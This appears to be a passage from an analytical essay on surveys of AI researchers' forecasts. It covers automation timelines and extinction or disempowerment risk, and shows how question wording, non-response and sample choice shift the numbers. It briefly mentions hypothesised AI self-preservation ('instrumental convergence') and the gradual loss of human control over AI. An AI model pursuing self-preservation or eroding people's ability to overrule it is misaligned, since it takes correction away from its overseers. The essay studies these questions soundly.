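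Neither the mean nor the median is clearly right. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. Many statisticians like the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance. But it fails here because many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can reduce the group's forecast to zero.

Pooling answers about tasks with answers about occupations is also debatable. Adamczewski argues that readers will remember only one number, so the analyst should choose it, and that AI Impacts already pools the two answer formats. Pooling tasks and occupations makes sense if HLMI and FAOL describe the same event. But if many FAOL respondents were forecasting adoption, the pooled date of 2073 combines forecasts of two different events and is not a valid forecast of either. His other recommendation, to show how much respondents disagree,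 is easier to accept. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

### A share of panelists or a probability

Wording can also cause trouble when someone reports the answers. This happened in 2025 to the Forecasting Research Institute with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and other forecasters. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

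But panelists had forecast a vote instead. According to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), they were asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think she is 90% likely to win, but her chance of winning can't be worked out from the expected vote share alone.

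Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it. Her average expectation is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. The result she thinks most likely is 10%, and her own probability of rapid progress is 20%. Any of the three is a sensible answer, depending on how she understands the question. The institute penalizes the square of the error, so 24% is the answer with the best expected score, but few people would work that out in the middle of a long survey. At least one panelist, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question.

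The critics also objected that the report left out the words "best matching", although a scenario can be the closest of three without coming true. They argued too that even the slow scenario was "extremely aggressive", so a panelist who expected little progress had no suitable option and might have adjusted upward to fit the scale. This is their weakest objection, because the institute's staff replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened, so it was not obviously too ambitious. The disagreement shows how differently people can read the same description.

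The staff had a reasonable defense of the unusual question. The institute wants to score its panelists for accuracy and reward them, but people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a vote of the panel settles the matter. One staff member also pointed out that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. The critic who explained the error in most detail noted that it concerned one of 18 questions and accepted that it did not undermine the whole report.

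The institute corrected the text in November 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new sentence matches the question, but the institute still can't tell which question each panelist had in mind, and the 23% is now of little use for judging how likely rapid progress is. If the institute had asked panelists first for the probability of rapid progress and then for a forecast of the vote, it would have had both their opinions and a forecast it could score.

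Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI Never* describes a later study by the institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, in which economists gave a 47% probability to moderate progress by 2030 and 14% to rapid progress. The scenarios resemble LEAP's, but readers comparing the 14% with the earlier 23% should first check that the economists were forecasting progress and not a vote.

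### What a policymaker can still infer

Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable", which is fair for the dates themselves. When a policy would make sense if full automation is feasible by 2047 but not if it takes until 2116, policymakers cannot use the survey to decide whether to adopt it.

Changes over time are more reliable, because a wording effect that stays about the same from one round to the next mostly cancels out when the rounds are compared. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait fell from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL, a drop of about 35% in each case. In 2024 the waits fell again, by a quarter for HLMI and a fifth for FAOL. The answer format doesn't reverse the trend either. Even the more pessimistic format gave a wait of 34 years for HLMI in 2023, which is shorter than the 37 years from both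 formats combined in 2022.

The two wordings have not always shown the same trend. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so a reader who saw only one of them could have concluded either that opinion was stable or that skepticism was growing. A trend is more credible when it appears under both wordings, as it has since 2022.

Even when the wording stays the same, however, different people may respond to each survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) avoids this problem by comparing the answers of 49 people with those the same people gave in 2016. The sample is tiny, but a change in those answers can't come from different people taking part. The paper also distinguishes "human-level" from "high-level" machine intelligence when it compares forecasts, and anyone comparing dates from different surveys should do the same.

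The early end of the forecasts varies less with wording than the middle. In 2023 the averaged chance reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% mark. A government that wants plans ready for an unlikely but early arrival would therefore start soon under either wording. For FAOL, though, the 10% average comes from a minority with high estimates. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave it only a 2% chance within twenty years.

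## How much do risk estimates change with the wording of the question?

Wording has affected AI researchers' estimates of extreme risk much less than their predicted dates for full automation, at least under the wordings AI Impacts has tried. In 2023, it asked about the worst outcomes in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three and 10% for the other. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public in a very different way, their median estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. Nobody appears to have published the same test on AI researchers, so their answers may look stable partly because the four questions are so similar.

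### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Every respondent answered the question about five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the worst of which is "extremely bad". At the end of the questionnaire, each also got one of three questions, assigned at random, about an extinction-level outcome.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
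| Extremely bad long-run effect of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction-level outcome from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction-level outcome from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction-level outcome from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

(In one passage Grace and colleagues describe these shares as people who gave "greater than 10%", and some news reports repeat it. It must be a slip for "at least 10%". If 51% had given more than 10% on the control question, the median would be above 10% too.)

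Because the medians are so close, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined were extinction-level. The means fit this less well. On average, respondents gave a 9% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but those who got the general extinction question gave about a 16% chance to an extinction-level outcome. If extinction-level outcomes are one kind of extremely bad outcome, they can't be more likely than the whole category. The same people answered both kinds of question, so the gap can't come from two groups with different views.

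Someone could consistently hold both views. The question with five boxes assumes that HLMI exists, so it leaves out any disaster that weaker AI causes first, such as an engineered plague. A respondent might also expect machines to take charge permanently but not consider this extremely bad. The format probably also matters. To put 50% in the worst of five boxes, a respondent has to take those points away from better outcomes, while the stand-alone question doesn't force that comparison. An analyst who multiplies the mean probability by the size of the loss would get a result nearly twice as large from the stand-alone question.

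### A narrower question with a higher answer

In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 5% to the general question and 10% to the control question. The control answer should not be the higher of the two, because loss of control is only one of the risks that the general question covers. If researchers put the general risk at 10%, with six points for systems that people can't control and four for people who use AI to make weapons, they should answer 10% to the general question and 6% to the control question.

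No individual broke the rule, because each person saw only one of these two questions. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should hold nearly the same views, and one group that gave both answers would be contradicting itself. Some of the difference may be noise. In 2023, 47% of one group and 51% of the other gave a probability of at least 10%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. However, coherent answers would be lower for the control question, rather than equal, unless respondents thought that AI could bring about such an outcome in no other way. That is unlikely, since 73% of respondents said that dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern.

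Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. A specific story can feel more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, because the details make it easier to imagine. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" tells respondents how a disaster might happen, which they have to work out for themselves when the question mentions only "future AI advances".

Nobody can use these answers to divide the risk by cause, because subtracting the control median from the general median would put the risk from everything except loss of control at minus 5%. A government deciding whether to spend more on preventing misuse or on keeping AI under control will need other evidence.

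In the FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace relies on the same rule of probability, arguing that if the median chance is 5% within 100 years, the chance over all time must be at least 5%. The logic is right, but respondents don't reliably follow it, so it may not predict what they would have answered. She doesn't need this argument, though, because respondents asked the question with no time limit gave a median of 5%.

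Respondents did pay some attention to the time limit. The limit reduced the share who gave at least 10% from 47% to 41%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. A small drop makes sense if they thought the danger would come with HLMI, which most of them expected within the century.

Deadlines can affect other people's estimates much more. In Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a study of 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.1%. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and also counted disasters in which AI at least halves the population and makes life much worse, the answers were 40% and 30%. The second question covers more time and more kinds of disaster, so the change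 isn't a framing effect. But a reader who saw only the second pair of numbers would hardly know that the groups disagreed.

### One in thirty million

The largest known effect of wording appeared in a survey that the institute ran alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

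In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample again, using a different format. It first showed them the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, a drop of nearly six orders of magnitude in each case.

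In a cost-benefit analysis, the choice between these forms of the question would outweigh every other factor. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to fewer than 300.

The second form changed both the examples and the format of the answer, so the drop could come from either. Karger reports a later test that suggests the examples were the cause. When his team removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me", so their number depended on which examples the institute had shown them. Karger isn't sure whether these people are very bad at judging small probabilities or are just trying to say that the risk is very low.

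The estimate of 1 in 30 million isn't necessarily closer to what people really believe than their answers in percentages, because the examples aren't neutral. Statisticians get the lightning figure by counting deaths, and nobody can do the same for extinctions. Listing extinction with freak accidents also suggests that it is another freak accident, which is what the two sides of the AI debate disagree about. The estimate is also extraordinarily confident. It implies that if 30 million civilizations developed AI in circumstances like ours, about one would die out as a result, and very few people could have good grounds for believing that.

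The 2% figure may be no better grounded, however. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI and human extinction, but when asked for a number, put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Most percentages people meet in daily life, such as the chance of rain or of a candidate winning, are between 1% and 99%. On that scale, 5% or even 15% can feel like "probably not".

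### Would researchers' answers fall as far?

If the same change of form affected AI researchers' answers as much, their 5% estimate would become about 1 in 12 million. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would reduce it to 1 in 12,000, and the surveys would make a very different impression on the public.

Grace doubts that this is a serious problem. She argues that a respondent whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good answer to the idea that people round up from a tiny number they already have in mind, but it doesn't address the possibility that they have no number in mind. Someone who thinks "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out" has to turn this into a figure on the spot, and whether they write 5% or 1 in a million may depend on the form.

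Some experts give estimates below 1% without a list of lightning strikes to prompt them. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* includes a 2022 chart of expert estimates of extinction by 2100, which range from 0.1% to 100% and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. So asking for a percentage doesn't prevent small answers, although the lowest estimate on the chart is still far above 1 in 30 million.

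Grace's better argument is about the high answers. She asks what 10% or 50% would mean if 5% means less than 1%. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 26% of respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 25% chance. It is hard to believe that they all meant "practically zero". If everyone who answered less than 25% did mean zero, the median would be zero, but the mean would still be at least 6.5% (26% of 25%). The mean is therefore much more robust than the median to this error, though not to careless high answers.

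Grace also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest. If 5% were just a slip, people should lower it as they think more and come across other rare events. This is weak evidence that it isn't a slip, because people who find AI alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it, and those who stopped worrying may have stopped thinking about it too. The median among people who had thought about the subject little or very little was also 5%. Grace uses that result to show that committed worriers don't drive the headline figure, and it supports that point well. It is less reassuring about framing effects, since a change in the question's form should most affect people without settled views.

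She is also right that the effect has appeared only once, among people who are not experts, and that the lower answers might not be the more reliable ones. Grace and colleagues add that quantitative training may protect AI researchers from the effect. There is also indirect evidence that specialists hold their views firmly. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and skilled generalist forecasters debated for four months in the tournament without either side moving the other much. But this doesn't show that specialists would be unaffected by a change in the form, which presents no argument.

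An experiment would be better evidence than any of these arguments, but as of September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the 1-in-X form on specialists or on its best forecasters. It was running a larger study of how people estimate low and middling probabilities, using questions with known answers, such as how many Americans die from bee or wasp stings. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. In late 2025, one of the institute's researchers commented under *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the panel's surveys also included tests of framing, with results to follow. The researcher treated the lightning experiment as evidence of a problem with measuring small probabilities, not with phrasing in general. On that reading, the experiment casts much more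 doubt on a 2% risk of extinction than on a 50% chance of HLMI.

Until someone tests how the wording of the question affects AI researchers' answers, the safest interpretation of their 5% or 10% estimates is that most of them do not call the risk negligible when they answer in percentages. Nobody has shown that these answers are precise enough to support an argument that requires the risk to be 5% rather than 0.5%.

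### Surveys that asked something else

Surveys of AI researchers can also seem to contradict each other when they measure different things. A researcher could put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10%, think AI will probably turn out well, and worry most about deepfakes. In the 2023 ESPAI, she would be among the 47% who gave at least 10% on the general question.

That year the Generation Lab, a polling company, asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". 52% said "somewhat optimistic", and only 17% were pessimistic to any degree. She would probably have been among the 52%, so the same opinion would be reported as reassurance in this poll and as alarm in ESPAI.

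It is harder to tell from a researcher's ESPAI answer how she would have answered Michael and colleagues' 2022 survey of computational linguists, in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly lead to a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. That outcome is less severe than the one in ESPAI, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but the question covers only this century and seems to leave out disasters that people cause with AI's help. Most of all, the answer depends on what "plausible" means. If it means "possible", nearly everyone with a risk estimate above zero should agree. If it means roughly "at least 10% likely", the 36% is close to the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome that much probability a year later. The 64% who disagreed may therefore include many people who would have answered 2% or 5% in ESPAI, so it would be wrong to report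 that they see no risk.

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), about 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. Our imaginary researcher would have named deepfakes. If all the respondents shared her views, the share naming existential risk would be 0%, even though every one of them gave extinction or something comparable a 10% chance. As Portfolio observes, the 3% therefore doesn't refute the ESPAI figures. But it does count against the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, which ESPAI can't test because it asks them about it directly.

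Lowering the bar for a catastrophe has a large effect too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds about 24 separate risks. For 18 of them, the experts saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, with a loss of $100 billion enough to count as catastrophic. Asking about so many risks separately may also have raised the estimates. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the total implied by the answers is lower, but it could still be far above what the same experts would say if asked about all AI risks at once.

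The 2019 survey drew on the same two conferences as ESPAI and found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. But AI Impacts notes that the 2019 survey's organizers reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so it would be risky to read the rise from 2% in 2019 to 5% in 2022 as growing alarm.

### What "disempowerment" adds to "extinction"

Grace explains that AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to its extinction questions to include futures that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. A future in which machines keep a few thousand humans in captivity forever would clearly count, and it would be odd to leave it out of an estimate of how badly AI could go.

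Other cases are harder to classify, and AI Impacts leaves each respondent to decide. People might live long and comfortable lives under machines that make every important decision and nobody can ever remove. This is permanent, and arguably severe, but some respondents may not think it comparable to extinction, and a few may even welcome it. In another case, a dictator might use AI to rule the world with no prospect of revolt. Nearly everyone would have lost power, but a human would still be in charge, so it is debatable whether the species has been disempowered.

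As a result, a respondent's 10% could mean 9% extinction and 1% disempowerment, or the reverse. Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for the smaller share, because some respondents wrote in other risks and AI researchers often seem more concerned about other things, but neither observation shows how large that share is. The institute's tournament shows that experts can separate levels of severity when asked. Its specialists gave a 6% chance to human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 20% chance to the death of a tenth of the world's population within a short period. AI Impacts could ask a random group of respondents to divide their estimate between extinction and disempowerment.

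Headline writers tend to drop the disempowerment half. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* does so in the title, although the article itself mentions disempowerment. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts about "humanity's downfall", which it defined as extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, caused by AI before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* prints that definition in full, so readers can see that the 60% to 80% estimates of three mathematics professors aren't necessarily for everyone dying. (Some of those polled said that too little is known to give any estimate, a view that disappears from a survey when it reports only percentages.)

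Summaries don't need to leave out disempowerment to be short. Portfolio's one-sentence summary of the 2024 results says that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction or loss of power. It omits the question's qualifier "permanent and severe" but includes both extinction and disempowerment.

The omission can mislead policymakers about what to prevent. People associate "extinction" with sudden, lethal events, such as an engineered virus or an attack by machines, and the natural response is to restrict dangerous capabilities. Humanity could also lose control gradually, as governments and companies hand more and more decisions to systems that work well, until nobody can take the decisions back. Preventing that may depend more on who keeps the legal authority and practical ability to overrule AI than on restricting capabilities, and a ministry that had read only about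 extinction might overlook this.

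## Whose views do the surveys record?

ESPAI records the views of researchers who recently published at leading AI venues and who chose to reply. The publication requirement excludes many people who know a lot about advanced AI, including staff at the companies that build the most capable systems. Of the people invited, 83% did not reply in 2022, 85% in 2023 and 90% in 2024.

### Who gets an invitation

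For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's publications and found email addresses for 92% of them. Roughly 1,600 messages bounced, which left 18,459 people who could have answered. Nobody is on this list, or sampling frame, because of their opinions, which is its advantage over Müller and Bostrom's conference contacts.

The list of researchers who published at the six venues is less good as a list of experts on the future of AI. A doctoral student who co-wrote one paper on image compression gets an invitation, while a laboratory's head of safety who published nothing that year does not. According to Portfolio, the organizers of the 2024 round think that researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less there. They may know most about how fast capabilities are growing. It is hard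 to guess how they would change the risk estimates, because they might be more alarmed than other researchers or more confident that they can control what they build, and they also earn their living from building it.

Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in interviews with the nonprofit Palisade Research, which has published 12 of its 22 recordings. SMARTmania notes that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade admits all of this. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but not how many. An anonymous survey of a random sample of laboratory staff would be far more useful.

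Company researchers who do publish are also less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues checked public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from 2023, and found that people working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. The median estimate for an extinction-level outcome was 5% in both industry and academia, so weighting industry correctly would barely change the result. This is only mildly reassuring about the frontier laboratories, because their staff are a small and unusual part of industry.

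The frame also leaves out researchers who study AI's effects on society. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, notes in Scientific American that the organizers don't invite authors from FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Adding four venues in 2023 hardly affected the answers, but those venues were technical, so this is little evidence of what ethics researchers would answer. The frame also excludes economists, security specialists and officials who don't publish on machine learning.

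Even a perfect list of AI researchers would overrepresent some views. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) remarked that people who think AI is promising are more likely to become AI researchers. People who expect the technology to stall tend to choose another career, which may make the field's timing forecasts too early. Some who find it too dangerous may leave the field, which would make the risk estimates too low.

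### What a low response rate allows

In 2023, 15% of the people contacted replied (2,778 of 18,459). In 2024, the organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10%. They then removed 472 respondents whom they had invited by mistake. These rates are ordinary for surveys of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues, whose 3% figure seems to contradict ESPAI, had a response rate of 4%, so any objection to ESPAI's response rate also applies to their survey.

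A survey with an ordinary response rate can still be seriously wrong. A critic commenting on Grace's post pointed out that leading medical journals want response rates above 60%, which limit how much the people who didn't reply could change the result. Suppose half of the respondents are "concerned", meaning they give an extinction-level outcome at least a 5% chance. If 60% of the people invited replied, concerned respondents make up 30% of everyone invited, and so do unconcerned respondents. The true share of concerned researchers in the whole group must therefore be between 30% and 70%. With a 15% response rate, it could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

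We can't determine where in that range the true figure lies from the response rate alone. Non-response biases a survey only if the people who don't reply hold different views from those who do. If replying is unrelated to a person's opinion of AI, a survey with a 15% response rate is accurate apart from ordinary sampling noise.

Suppose the true share were only 25%, half of what the survey found. Let x be the share of concerned researchers among non-respondents. Then

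0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × x = 25%,

so x is about 21%. One in five non-respondents would be concerned, compared with one in two respondents. Of every 1,000 people invited, 250 would be concerned and 750 would not, and each group would have sent 75 replies. That is a response rate of 30% for the concerned and 10% for the rest, so concern about AI would have to make people three times as likely to answer.

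| How much likelier concerned researchers are to reply | True share who are concerned | Share among non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 40% | 38% |
| 2 times | 33% | 30% |
| 3 times | 25% | 21% |
| 5 times | 17% | 11% |

The first two columns would be the same at a response rate of 10%. A falling response rate therefore doesn't make a survey more biased unless the remaining respondents are also a more selective group.

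In the same discussion, Paul Christiano found a threefold effect implausibly large, because the invitation was about AI progress in general and the largest differences between demographic groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were only about 1.5-fold. He would be surprised by even a twofold effect. He works on AI safety and was giving a judgment rather than a measurement, but the comparison with demographic differences is sensible. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. With a 1.5-fold effect, the true share would be 48% if concerned people were more likely to reply, or 67% if they were less likely to. Either figure would leave the survey's broad message intact, although 48% would no longer be "most researchers".

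### The charge that skeptics stayed away

Scientific American reported in 2024 that several researchers thought the survey was biased toward alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would one day exist.

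That assumption applies only to the question about five long-run outcomes. It probably didn't inflate the headline numbers, since respondents gave higher answers on average to the separate extinction questions, which don't include it.

Dietterich's refusal matters more as a sign of who might be missing. In 2023, 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction, so many of them probably left for reasons unrelated to extinction. If all of them thought the risk was below 5%, counting them would reduce the share of concerned researchers from 58% to 49%. Their absence could therefore explain why concerned researchers were a narrow majority rather than just under half, but it can't explain the concern that the survey found.

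AI Impacts reports that 95% of respondents reached the end of the 2023 survey, and that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Skeptics quitting at the extinction questions therefore can't explain the 2023 results. Dropouts could have had more effect in 2022, the round that produced the famous claim about half of AI researchers, because only 73% of respondents finished and the extinction questions came at the end. But the 2023 round got the same median of 10% on the loss-of-control question with hardly any dropouts, so dropouts probably don't explain the 2022 median either.

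None of this covers the roughly 15,200 people, 82% of those the organizers could reach, who never opened the survey. The main defense against bias at this stage is the vague invitation, but recipients could recognize the organizers or follow the links to earlier rounds. In 2022, Grace tested whether recognizing the organizers affected responses by sending invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Response rates were similar for all of them, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. The invitation also can't prevent bias from people's interest in the subject, since those who find the future of AI interesting may be more likely to open the survey and may expect more extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

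Paying respondents helps reduce this bias, since $50 attracts people who have no interest in the subject. In a 2023 pilot, the organizers offered payment to one of two random groups, and that group replied at a substantially higher rate. But $50 probably means more to a student than to a well-paid engineer, which may be one reason for the shortage of industry researchers among respondents. The critic who commented on Grace's post suggested inviting fewer people and offering each $100. Grace replied that her team had tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". AI Impacts still lists paying some people much more as a way to measure the remaining bias, and this would be worth trying.

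The strongest evidence that people already committed to worrying about AI did not dominate the results is that respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those who had thought about them a lot gave a median of 9%. Only 10% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. Even if all of them had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 53% of the remaining respondents would have done so too. AI safety researchers are probably more likely to reply than others, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations, but there are too few safety researchers to produce the median.

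This evidence can't rule out a mild bias among everyone else, since someone who has barely thought about AI risk could still be slightly more likely to reply because AI makes them uneasy. Another weakness is that much of the sample had no considered view, which Christiano regards as a much larger complication than non-response.

Some skeptics avoid the survey on principle. In 2024, the organizers gave people who declined to take part a link to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting long-term risks to take attention from present problems. Twelve answers prove very little. But if a tenth of all non-respondents stayed away because they thought the risk was below 5%, and the others resembled the respondents, the survey would have shown 50% of researchers putting the risk at 5% or more when the true share was 46%.

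Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation, suspects that the survey attracts junior people who get less email. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But 59% of those who did respond gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among people with more than 20 years in their field the figure was 48%, so veterans may be somewhat less worried. The organizers found that opinion differed more for people who did their undergraduate studies in Asia, whose median probability for an extinction-level outcome was 10%. This group was also less likely to reply, so correcting for this would make the overall estimate more pessimistic. Women also replied less often and gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

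### The funders

Critics also pointed to the survey's funding, which Grace and colleagues disclose came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on the danger of AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's influence on the field's agenda.

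Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then reintroduce it on purpose. These replies address deliberate manipulation, which was never very likely. Funders usually influence research by supporting people who already share their interests, which affects the questions that get asked. A survey with different backers might have had three questions about discrimination and one about extinction.

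Outsiders can check much of the rest, because the organizers registered their 2023 analysis plan in advance and published the full questionnaire and the anonymized answers. Adamczewski used this material to recalculate the timing forecasts. Such openness is a better safeguard than any assurance about motives, although outsiders still can't learn from it what non-respondents would have said.

### Other groups give other numbers

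Choosing a different group can change the estimate much more than non-response plausibly could.

| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 15 specialists in existential risk, same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 655 AI authors, ESPAI 2023 | Extinction-level outcome from AI within 100 years | 5% |
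| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The 2022 tournament asked only about extinction, so its figures should be somewhat lower than the others. The last two questions are much closer in meaning, although the one for safety leaders doesn't mention AI as the cause. Even so, the safety leaders' median is five times that of the AI authors.

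The 59 safety leaders were attendees at a summit on existential risk who agreed to have their answers made public. Their lowest estimate was 5%, whereas about a quarter of ESPAI respondents in 2024 gave 1% or less, so the sample included no one from the skeptical end of opinion among AI researchers. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is unlikely to spend a career reducing it, and the organizers warned that their sample was skewed in this way. This skew doesn't mean the safety leaders are wrong. People who become seismologists presumably think earthquakes are important, and nobody discounts their forecasts for that reason. But seismologists can test their ideas against thousands of past earthquakes, and safety researchers have no comparable record because no AI takeover has happened.

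The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* chose the respondents for its Nordic poll of November 2026. Omni reports that the three mathematics professors with estimates of 60% to 80% all work at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, while other respondents called the risk low and the evidence for an AI catastrophe very weak. The three professors are 6% of the sample, and as colleagues they may have influenced one another. A poll like this can show that serious people hold very different views, but the share holding each view depends on whom the journalists asked.

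### Familiarity with the arguments

One possible reason for these differences is that some experts have never encountered the arguments for concern about AI. Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with these ideas. The respondents fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

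It is tempting to conclude that skeptics would worry more if they did the reading. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of existential risk and economic growth, comes close to this when it says that disagreement "follows partly" from experts' varying exposure to safety considerations. Field's result can't establish that. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to look them up, and those who find the first few arguments weak may stop reading. A survey would find the same pattern in each case. (People who can define the most terms in astrology probably believe in it more than average, too.)

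Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a random half of a group of AI experts the best arguments on both sides and comparing the two halves' estimates a few months later. Until someone runs this experiment, Field's finding is a good reason to ask skeptics whether they know the arguments they reject, but not a reason to ignore their estimates.

If only a fifth of experts know one of the central concepts in the debate, ESPAI's thousands of answers may contain far fewer informed opinions. But 78% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who don't know the theory still believe the subject matters.

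### Expert in what?

An estimate of extinction risk depends on judgments about what AI will be able to do, whether its developers can control it, how companies and governments will use it, and whether people could stop a disaster once it began. Researchers who publish on machine learning have the best claim to expertise on what AI will be able to do, though laboratory staff may know more about the next year or two. Safety researchers have spent the most time on control. Neither machine learning nor safety training covers how a government behaves in a crisis or how hard it is to make and release an engineered virus. Biosecurity specialists know more about viruses, but few of them can judge how much a future model would help an attacker.

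GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes an MIT study that tried to survey a broader group. Its 272 experts specialize in assessing AI risks and came from industry, academia, government and civil society in 37 countries. In their estimates, reasonable, cost-effective precautions by developers and governments reduced the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome from 18 to five. Policymakers need comparisons of this kind, and ESPAI doesn't include them. The drawback is that these specialists, like the safety leaders, had already decided that AI risk deserves their time.

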